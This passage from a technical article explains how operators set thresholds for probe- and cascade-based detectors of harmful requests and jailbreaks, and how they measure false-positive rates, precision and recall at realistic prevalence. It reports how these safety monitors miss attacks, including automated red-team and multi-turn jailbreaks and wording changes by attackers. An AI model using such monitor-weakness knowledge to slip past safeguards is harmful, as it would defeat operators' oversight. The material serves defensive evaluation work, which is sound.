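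A low false-positive rate across all traffic can also hide a high rate for some users. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, although all had the same 0.1% target on WildChat. If 1% of harmless requests concern biology or chemistry, and all the false alarms fall on them, an overall false-positive rate of 0.05% means that the system refuses 5% of these requests. An operator can check for this by applying the threshold to a separate harmless sample from each important group of users.

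### Weighing misses against false alarms

Kramár and colleagues at Google chose thresholds for their Gemini probes by weighing false positives against missed attacks. They list 3,175 training examples: 1,928 short attacks, 41 attacks spread over several turns, and 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts. Attacks make up 62% of these. They say they also trained on hard negatives, such as harmless questions about past security breaches, but the list has no separate entry for them, so another entry may include them.

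In their weighted sum of validation errors, a flagged ordinary prompt had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a flagged hard negative 2. They reasoned that a probe should almost never flag an ordinary prompt, but that an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable. According to their overview of the data, though, the validation sets held only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the weight on hard negatives seems to have had no effect on the thresholds. It did count when they compared probes on test data.

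These weights apply to rates, so they imply different values for single errors depending on how common attacks are. The expected cost per request is

π × (share of attacks missed) × C_miss + (1−π) × (false-positive rate) × C_alarm,

where C_miss is the cost of one missed attack and C_alarm the cost of one false alarm. This is proportional to the researchers' weighted sum if

C_miss / C_alarm = (5/50) × (1−π)/π.

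At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 9,999, which gives the figure of about 1,000 false alarms per missed attack. At one in 1,000, it is about 100. The validation data had 483 attacks and 8,283 ordinary prompts, or about 17 ordinary prompts per attack, so in that data one missed attack counted only as much as 1.7 false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. This led to fewer false alarms but to what they call extremely high miss rates, so they raised the weight to 5. They published results for both weights, and the table shows those for the probe they selected for further study, which takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

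| Error on test data | Weight of 5 on misses | Weight of 1 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Very long harmless prompts flagged | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 11.48% | 1.64% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 3.03% | 9.96% |
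| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Automated red-team attacks missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |

The two columns may come from different trained probes. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest weighted validation error, so changing the weights could also change which probe they kept.

Suppose a million requests include 100 attacks. At the rates for ordinary short prompts and short attacks, the first setting would catch 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, for a precision of 1.3%. The second would catch 83 attacks and raise about 2,100 false alarms, for a precision of 3.8%. The first setting therefore catches eight more attacks but raises about 4,900 more false alarms, or about 600 per additional attack caught. It is the better choice if a missed attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, as the weight of 5 implies at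 this prevalence. A weight of 1 lowers that figure to 200, which makes the second setting better.

Unlike the quantile rule, this method doesn't fix the false-positive rate in advance. On ordinary short test prompts, the probes' false-positive rates ranged from 0.1% to 1.9%. Kramár and colleagues sometimes used strict limits on false-positive rates in earlier work, but found the results confusing because a tiny change in the rate could move a probe across a limit. They also deliberately made this a difficult test of the thresholds, using validation prompts unrelated to coding and ordinary test prompts that were all about coding, and therefore closer to requests for help with a cyberattack.

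The weighted method also needs positives, and choosing them badly affects the threshold. If the validation attacks are easier to catch than real ones, their scores lie further above those of harmless prompts, and a fairly high threshold can appear to have little effect on recall. An operator can combine the two methods by capping the false-positive rate with the quantile rule, then using the available positives to check whether a different cap would give a better trade-off between missed attacks and false positives.

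### Adding a second stage

A strict threshold on a cheap probe limits false alarms but may miss many attacks. In a cascade, the probe has a loose threshold, and a slower, more accurate detector checks the cases it flags. Let r₁ and f₁ be the recall and false-positive rate of the first stage. Let r₂ and f₂ be the same rates for the second stage, measured only on the cases that the first stage passes on. Then

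true alarms : false alarms = π/(1−π) × r₁/f₁ × r₂/f₂.

The formula holds even if the two detectors tend to make the same mistakes, because r₂ and f₂ already reflect any overlap.

The rates for Anthropic's final system show how much a second stage can raise precision. In the million-request example, a first stage that passes on 5.5% of traffic selects 55,000 requests. If it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones, its precision is 0.17%. The second stage then flags 500 of the 55,000, or 0.9%. If these include 90 of the 95 harmful requests, precision rises to 18%. The recall figures are hypothetical, since Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't report recall on production traffic.

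The first threshold limits what the whole system can catch, because the second stage never examines a harmful request that the first one lets through. Overall recall is r₁ × r₂. In their earlier cascade without a probe, the researchers therefore set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of their internal red-team examples, and accepted that about 10% of traffic would go to the second stage. The small first-stage classifier still processed all traffic and used about 77% of the system's compute. A probe removes most of this computation.

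The operator can then set the second threshold with the quantile rule. The operator runs every harmless case in the sample through the cascade and assigns the lowest possible score to any case the first stage doesn't pass on. A target of 0.05% still requires at least 1,999 harmless cases, but if the first stage passes on 5.5% of them, the second detector has to score only about 110.

The second stage of Anthropic's final system combines the probe with a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Its score is 0.55 times the probe's log odds plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so an extreme probe score can still affect the decision. According to Anthropic, the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

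The newer system's lower overhead does not seem to have made it easier to attack. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older system, which used separate input and output classifiers. These counts are too small to prove an improvement. At the older system's rate, red-teamers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding at most one.

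Kramár and colleagues built a different kind of cascade, with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts requests below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. To choose the thresholds, they started by sending every request to the language model. They then used the probe's score alone for more and more of the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring requests, at each step extending whichever end added the least error per language model call avoided. When about 8% of requests went to the language model, the cascade's weighted error was lower than that of either detector alone. They made this comparison by trying many thresholds on the test data, and most of the differences were within the margin of error.

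This design saves calls to the language model on clear attacks, but leaves the probe's most confident false alarms unchecked. If an operator wants an overall false-positive rate of 0.05%, the share of harmless requests above the upper threshold must be below 0.05%, because the language model will add some false alarms. When harm is rare, skipping the language model on real attacks saves few calls, so sending it every high-scoring request adds little computation.

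## Measuring false-positive rate and precision at real prevalence

After choosing a threshold, an operator needs to measure how often the detector raises false alarms in use and what fraction of its alarms are real. A test set in which half the cases are harmful can help estimate the false-alarm rate, but it doesn't directly show what fraction of alarms will be real in use.

### What a balanced test can report

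A balanced test set gives valid estimates of recall, the false-positive rate and the AUROC for the kinds of cases it contains, because these metrics don't depend on the ratio of positives to negatives. Precision and accuracy do depend on it, so their values on a balanced test set don't apply to real traffic.

McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. On balanced data, these rates give a precision of 97.7%. With the same rates, precision would fall to 4.1% if one case in 1,000 were high-stakes, and to 0.4% if one in 10,000 were. Accuracy would rise from 71% on balanced data to 98.9% at one in 1,000.

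The mix of negatives needs a similar correction. If a test reports the false-positive rate separately for each kind of harmless case, then

false-positive rate in traffic = Σ s_k·f_k,

where s_k is the share of harmless traffic that belongs to kind k and f_k is the false-positive rate for that kind. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 1.23% of very long ones, 6.71% of short hard negatives and 11.48% of multi-turn hard negatives. Pooling equal numbers of each would give a false-positive rate of 5.0%. If harmless traffic were 97% ordinary short prompts, 1% long prompts, 1.5% short security questions and 0.5% multi-turn security conversations, the rate would be 0.85%. These shares are invented, but an operator could estimate the real ones by sorting a few thousand requests by topic and length.

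Reweighting can't make up for kinds of cases that are missing from the test. It also can't fix a test in which something other than harm reveals the label, as text length and position did in the standard prompt-injection test that Kale and Vishwanath examined.

### Removing the ambiguous cases

McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous cases from their test sets. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably makes both error rates lower than they would be in use, because ambiguous cases are likely to be the ones a probe gets wrong.

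Suppose a probe catches 43% of clear positives and flags 1% of clear negatives. Suppose also that 30% of positives in traffic are ambiguous and the probe catches only 20% of these, while 10% of negatives are ambiguous and it flags 10% of them. Overall recall is then 36% and the false-positive rate is 1.9%. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, precision is 1.9%, compared with 4.1% if all examples were clear. If the operator raises the threshold to bring the false-positive rate back to 1%, recall falls further.

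These figures are hypothetical, but McKenzie and colleagues report that their probes did worse on datasets where the concept was more ambiguous and people agreed less about the labels. A test could keep the ambiguous cases and report them separately. It could also give the error rates twice, counting the ambiguous cases first as positives and then as negatives, to show how much the result depends on the definition of harm.

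### Why routing by the median fails in traffic

In McKenzie and colleagues' cascade, a language model also scores the k% of cases whose probe scores are closest to the median. When k is 10, these are the cases between the 45th and 55th percentiles. Their final score is the average of the probe's score and the language model's, and all other cases keep the probe's score.

This rule suits balanced test sets but not traffic, where the median case is harmless. McKenzie and colleagues tested it only on balanced data, so the following estimate of its effect in traffic is inferred from the arithmetic.

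This example assumes that scores for harmful and harmless requests are normally distributed with the same spread, and that the AUROC is 0.916, the probes' average on the outside datasets. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, about half of the harmful ones rank in the top 3% of traffic. If the median rule sent the middle 10% of traffic to the language model, it would include one or two of the 100 harmful requests, while sending the top 10% would include about 75. The median rule would have to send about 95% of traffic to reach the half that rank in the top 3%.

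McKenzie and colleagues report that their cascade can match a language model's performance with a half to a third of the computation, but such savings may therefore not carry over to real traffic. They also tried selecting cases from the top or bottom of the ranking, but selecting around the median performed most consistently on their balanced data. In real traffic, selecting from the top would probably do better.

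Kramár and colleagues describe a simple alternative that sends on every request whose score is within a fixed distance of the decision threshold. This range of scores stays near the boundary between flagged and unflagged requests, no matter how rare harm is.

### Choosing a metric

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports several metrics side by side. Its method is meant to reduce false alarms caused by single technical terms in harmless scientific conversations. It starts from the probe design of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, but trains on the mean of the eight highest 16-token averages, so several passages have to support an alarm. It also penalises uneven scores within harmless conversations.

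The strongest comparison probe already had an AUROC of 97.40%. The new probe closed 31.2% of the gap to 100%, reaching about 98.2%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, recall rose by 35.55% in relative terms. If recall had been 60%, for example, it would have risen to 81%. A gain of less than one point in AUROC can therefore accompany a large gain in recall at the thresholds an operator might use.

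Two detectors can have the same AUROC but very different value in practice. In the hypothetical example below, the scores of harmless requests follow the same normal distribution for both detectors. Detector A's scores for harmful requests have the same spread as its scores for harmless ones, while Detector B's scores for harmful requests have twice that spread and a higher average than A's.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
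|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 66% | 84% |
| Recall at a 0.01% false-positive rate | 17% | 62% |
| Precision at 62% recall, balanced test | 98.8% | 99.98% |
| Precision at 62% recall, prevalence of one in 10,000 | 0.8% | 38% |

The last two rows are points on a precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. The curve shows what precision an operator can expect at each level of recall, but only for the prevalence at which it was drawn. At 62% recall, the two detectors look almost equally good on balanced data, but in traffic A would raise about 120 false alarms for every true one, while B would raise fewer than two. The area under the curve also depends on prevalence. For a detector that scores at random, it is about 0.5 on balanced data and 0.0001 at a prevalence of one in 10,000, so areas from test sets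 with different class ratios are not comparable. A developer can redraw the curve for any prevalence by applying the precision formula at each threshold.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate does not have this problem, but the rate has to be one the operator would accept. When harm is rare, that rate may be far below 1%. One of the main tests in He et al. has about 7,000 positives and 11,000 negatives. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, about one of those negatives would score above the threshold, which is too few to measure recall reliably.

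They also measured the false-positive rate on each test set's own negatives. This is a fair way to compare how well probes rank cases, but a deployed probe usually has a single threshold for all traffic. A threshold that flags 1% of one set may flag far more of another, as happened with Gemini's probes.

He et al. use AUROC on a logarithmic scale as their default metric because it closely tracks recall at a 1% false-positive rate. It covers a range of low false-positive rates, so it depends less on the few negatives near any one threshold. The metric is useful for comparing designs, but operators still need recall at the threshold they plan to use to forecast the number of true alarms.

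### How many harmless cases a test needs

A detector that flags none of its harmless test cases may still have a false-positive rate that is too high for use. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent cases is (1−f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% confidence limit of approximately

f = 3/n.

With no false alarms in 812 cases, for example, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.37%. In the million-request example, that rate would produce about 3,700 false alarms alongside 90 true ones, a precision of 2.4%.

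To support a claim that the false-positive rate is at most 0.05%, a test needs about 6,000 harmless cases with no false alarms, and for 0.01% it needs about 30,000. If the detector raises some false alarms, the same number of cases supports only a higher limit on the rate.

| False alarms in the test | Upper 95% limit on the rate | Cases needed to support a rate of at most 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 6,000 |
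| 1 | 4.7/n | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 12,600 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 21,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 33,900 |

A detector that raises one false alarm in 2,000 harmless cases has a measured false-positive rate of 0.05%, but its true rate could be 0.24%. The quantile rule can set a threshold for a 0.05% target with 1,999 harmless cases because it only has to meet the target on average across calibration samples. Showing that a particular threshold meets the target requires more harmless cases, separate from those used to set it.

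Many published test sets are too small to measure precisely the false-positive rates reported on them. The doctor-patient set used by McKenzie and colleagues has 86 test cases, half of them negative. One false alarm among 43 negatives is a rate of 2.3%, so recall at a 1% false-positive rate on this set is recall with no false alarms. Every rate that Kramár and colleagues report for multi-turn hard negatives is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the set has 61 conversations. If so, the selected probe's rate of 11.48% represents seven false alarms and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 22%.

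The same calculation applies to recall. Roger's probe for advice on theft caught all 46 positives in its validation set, but a probe that misses 6% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 46.

These limits assume that the cases are independent. If a developer wrote 812 prompts by making 20 variations on each of about 40 templates, the detector would tend to give the same result for all variations of one template. In the worst case, the test would provide only as much information as about 40 independent cases, and the upper limit on the false-positive rate would be around 7%.

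### Auditing live traffic

An operator can measure precision directly by labeling a random sample of real alarms. In the million-request example, the detector flags 10,089 requests, of which 90 are harmful. A sample of 500 would contain four or five harmful requests on average. If it contains four, the estimated precision is 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 2.0%. The same sample gives a much more accurate estimate of the false-positive rate. At least 98% of alarms are false across that interval, so the false-positive rate must be between 0.99% and 1.01%.

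Measuring recall is much harder, because the operator also has to know how many harmful requests the detector missed. Here it missed ten, which are among 989,911 unflagged requests. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged requests would contain 0.01 of them on average, and finding even one would suggest about 990 misses instead of ten. If the sample contained none, as it would 99% of the time, the operator still couldn't rule out almost 3,000 misses, or a recall as low as 3%.

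Dividing the traffic into more score bands helps, because missed harmful requests are more likely to score just below the threshold. The operator labels a random sample from each band and weights each labelled request by the number of requests in its band divided by the number labelled in that band. Adding up the weights of the requests labelled harmful gives an estimate of the total number of harmful requests.

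For a rare event, this estimate varies least if the operator divides the labels between the bands in proportion to

√(requests in the band × harmful requests in the band).

Suppose eight of the ten missed requests are among the 40,000 that score just below the threshold. The table shows how the operator would divide 3,000 labels.

| Score band | Requests | Harmful | Labels | Weight of each label |
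|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,089 | 90 | 987 | 10 |
| Just below the threshold | 40,000 | 8 | 586 | 68 |
| All others | 949,911 | 2 | 1,427 | 666 |

The estimated total has a standard error of about 53, compared with 183 for 3,000 labels spread at random over all traffic. To reduce the standard error to 20, the operator would need about 21,000 labels with these bands and 250,000 without them. In practice, the operator doesn't know how many harmful requests each band contains and would have to estimate this from a pilot sample or calibrated scores.

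The standard error can be misleading because most of the uncertainty comes from rare, very large errors. A typical audit would find about nine harmful requests in the top band and none in the others, giving an estimated total near 90. About one audit in 300 would find a harmful request in the lowest band, which would add 666 to the estimate. Reporting the bands separately, with an upper limit for each, is therefore safer. Even if none of the 1,427 requests labeled in the lowest band were harmful, that band could still contain up to about 2,000 harmful requests.

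Operators can also use importance sampling, as Dobi and colleagues do at Pinterest. They select requests with a probability that rises smoothly with the score, then weight each label by the inverse of that probability. If the scores are calibrated, the best selection probability is proportional to the square root of the probability of harm, so a request with a 1% chance of being harmful should be ten times as likely to be selected as one with a 0.01% chance. If the scores are wrong, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased, as long as every request had some chance of selection.

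### Errors in the labels

The large weights on unflagged requests also magnify labelling errors. Suppose reviewers wrongly label 1% of harmless requests as harmful. In a sample of 1,000 unflagged requests, they would find about ten apparent misses, which would scale up to about 9,900 misses in all traffic, when there are really ten. In a sample of 500 flagged requests, they would label about five harmless requests as harmful, in addition to the four or five that really are, roughly doubling the estimated precision.

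A second reviewer could check every request labelled harmful, which takes little time because there are so few. If the second reviewer also wrongly labels 1% of harmless requests, independently of the first, the sample of 1,000 would still contain, on average, 0.1 harmless requests that both reviewers labelled harmful. Scaled up to all traffic, that is 99 false misses, ten times the true number of misses. The reviewers' errors are also unlikely to be independent, since both see the same ambiguous requests. Failing to recognise harm matters less, because overlooking 20% of harmful requests lowers the estimate by only 20%.

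Labels on constructed positives can be wrong too. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro hide known attack requests in stories to test their probes against new attacks. The rewriting could turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and a probe that correctly didn't flag it would be counted as missing an attack. To prevent this, they had another model check that each rewritten request drew a harmful response. They still suspect that labelling errors account for some of the misses they measured on known jailbreaks.

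### Shadow deployment

A shadow deployment like Anthropic's measures the flag rate on the real mix of topics, languages and prompt lengths, which a constructed test set can only approximate. When harm is rare, the flag rate is close to the false-positive rate.

At a flag rate of 0.05%, a million requests produce about 500 alarms, and chance alone would change that number by about 4% from one million requests to the next. Differences between weekdays and weekends, or between customer groups, may be larger. A shadow deployment therefore needs to run long enough to capture these differences, even if the first day provides enough requests.

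A shadow deployment can't measure precision or recall without labels, so the operator has to combine it with an audit. It makes the audit easier for detectors of harmful answers, because the model finishes its answer even when the detector would have stopped it, and reviewers can see whether the answer was harmful. If the operator stores the score of every request, they can work out how many alarms any other threshold would have produced. They can also reuse the labelled sample, with the same weights, to test a new detector. This works less well if the new detector flags many requests that the old one scored low, because the sample contains few of those and each has a large weight.

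A detector in a shadow deployment never refuses anything, so users and attackers don't react to it. Once it starts refusing requests, users may repeat or reword harmless requests that were blocked, and attackers may look for wording the detector misses. The flag rate and recall measured in advance may no longer apply.

Developers who can't yet run a detector on live traffic can test it on traffic from another product. Kramár and colleagues trained on ordinary prompts from one Google service, then validated and tested on prompts from another. This checks whether the false-positive rate changes in a different setting, though the measured rate may not match the rate in the service where the probe will run.

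### Events too rare to observe

Audits can't measure the prevalence of an event that hasn't happened yet, such as serious misbehaviour by the model. Several groups have tried to estimate the probability of such events from the model.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of the problem. They fed random text of a specified type, such as strings of Python code, into small language models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and found the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They limited their estimation methods to about 65,000 runs of the model. With that many runs, random sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true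 probability is one in a million or one in a billion.

One group of methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then gives them less weight to correct for the search. Another method extrapolated from activations by splitting each one into two parts and recombining parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turned n activations into n² artificial ones. Importance sampling did best, and both approaches did better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the activation method because importance sampling requires finding an example of the event, which may be impossible even when its probability is easy to estimate.

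Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and true probabilities but got a less favourable result for importance sampling, whose estimates were often zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which removes the zeros but isn't possible in practice. Parulekar and Liu scored the estimates without this adjustment.

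Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of fairly common steps. For example, if 10% of activations pass a first level, 10% of those pass a second, and so on for six levels, one in a million passes all six. At each level, the method discards the activations that fall short and generates new ones from those that remain. Its estimates were less biased than the recombination method's, which tended to be too high, but its errors varied more from token to token. The recombination method did better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily. The best method therefore depends on whether it is worse to miss a real risk or to prepare for one too small to matter.

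These experiments also suggest caution about estimating low false-positive rates by fitting a normal distribution to a probe's scores. An operator with 2,000 harmless scores might do this to find the threshold that one harmless request in 100,000 would exceed. Wu and Hilton tried a similar approach on the models' outputs, and it did barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen probability. When Parulekar and Liu tuned their method, assuming normally distributed activations produced errors about five times as large as assuming a distribution with more extreme values. If a probe's scores also have more extreme values than a normal distribution would, the operator's threshold would be too low.

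*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) covers full answers from larger models. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each model. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

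An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and even a very small error rate could affect these figures. If the judge wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would have at least one apparently harmful answer even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Estimates of the average probability of harm are less sensitive to such errors, unless that probability is also around one in 10,000.

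Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by taking answers from an altered version of the model that was more likely to respond harmfully. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The method matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how often the harm will occur in use.

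Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, addressed this by studying how risk varies across many requests. For each request, they estimated p, the probability that the model responds with a certain harmful behaviour. They then forecast the highest p in a much larger set of requests:

1. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten requests with the highest scores.
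3. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the smaller shares that matter in a larger deployment.

If the line fits, log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a p of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, so the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

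Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. For requests seeking dangerous chemical or biological information, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time. This is further evidence against extrapolating from typical cases to extreme ones. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful output, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes much more computation.

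A prevalence forecast that is only accurate to within a factor of ten isn't good enough to predict a detector's precision, though it can help a developer decide whether to prepare for an event. For a detector with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a forecast prevalence of one in 10,000 implies a precision of 15%. If the true prevalence is ten times lower, precision is 2%, and if it is ten times higher, precision is 64%.

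Jones and colleagues also assume in all their forecasts that deployment requests come from the same source as the test requests. They suggest drawing test requests from past use or a small trial release, and repeating the forecast during deployment as new requests arrive. They did not test what happens when attackers change their requests in response to the model, which could make the riskiest requests much more common than they assumed.
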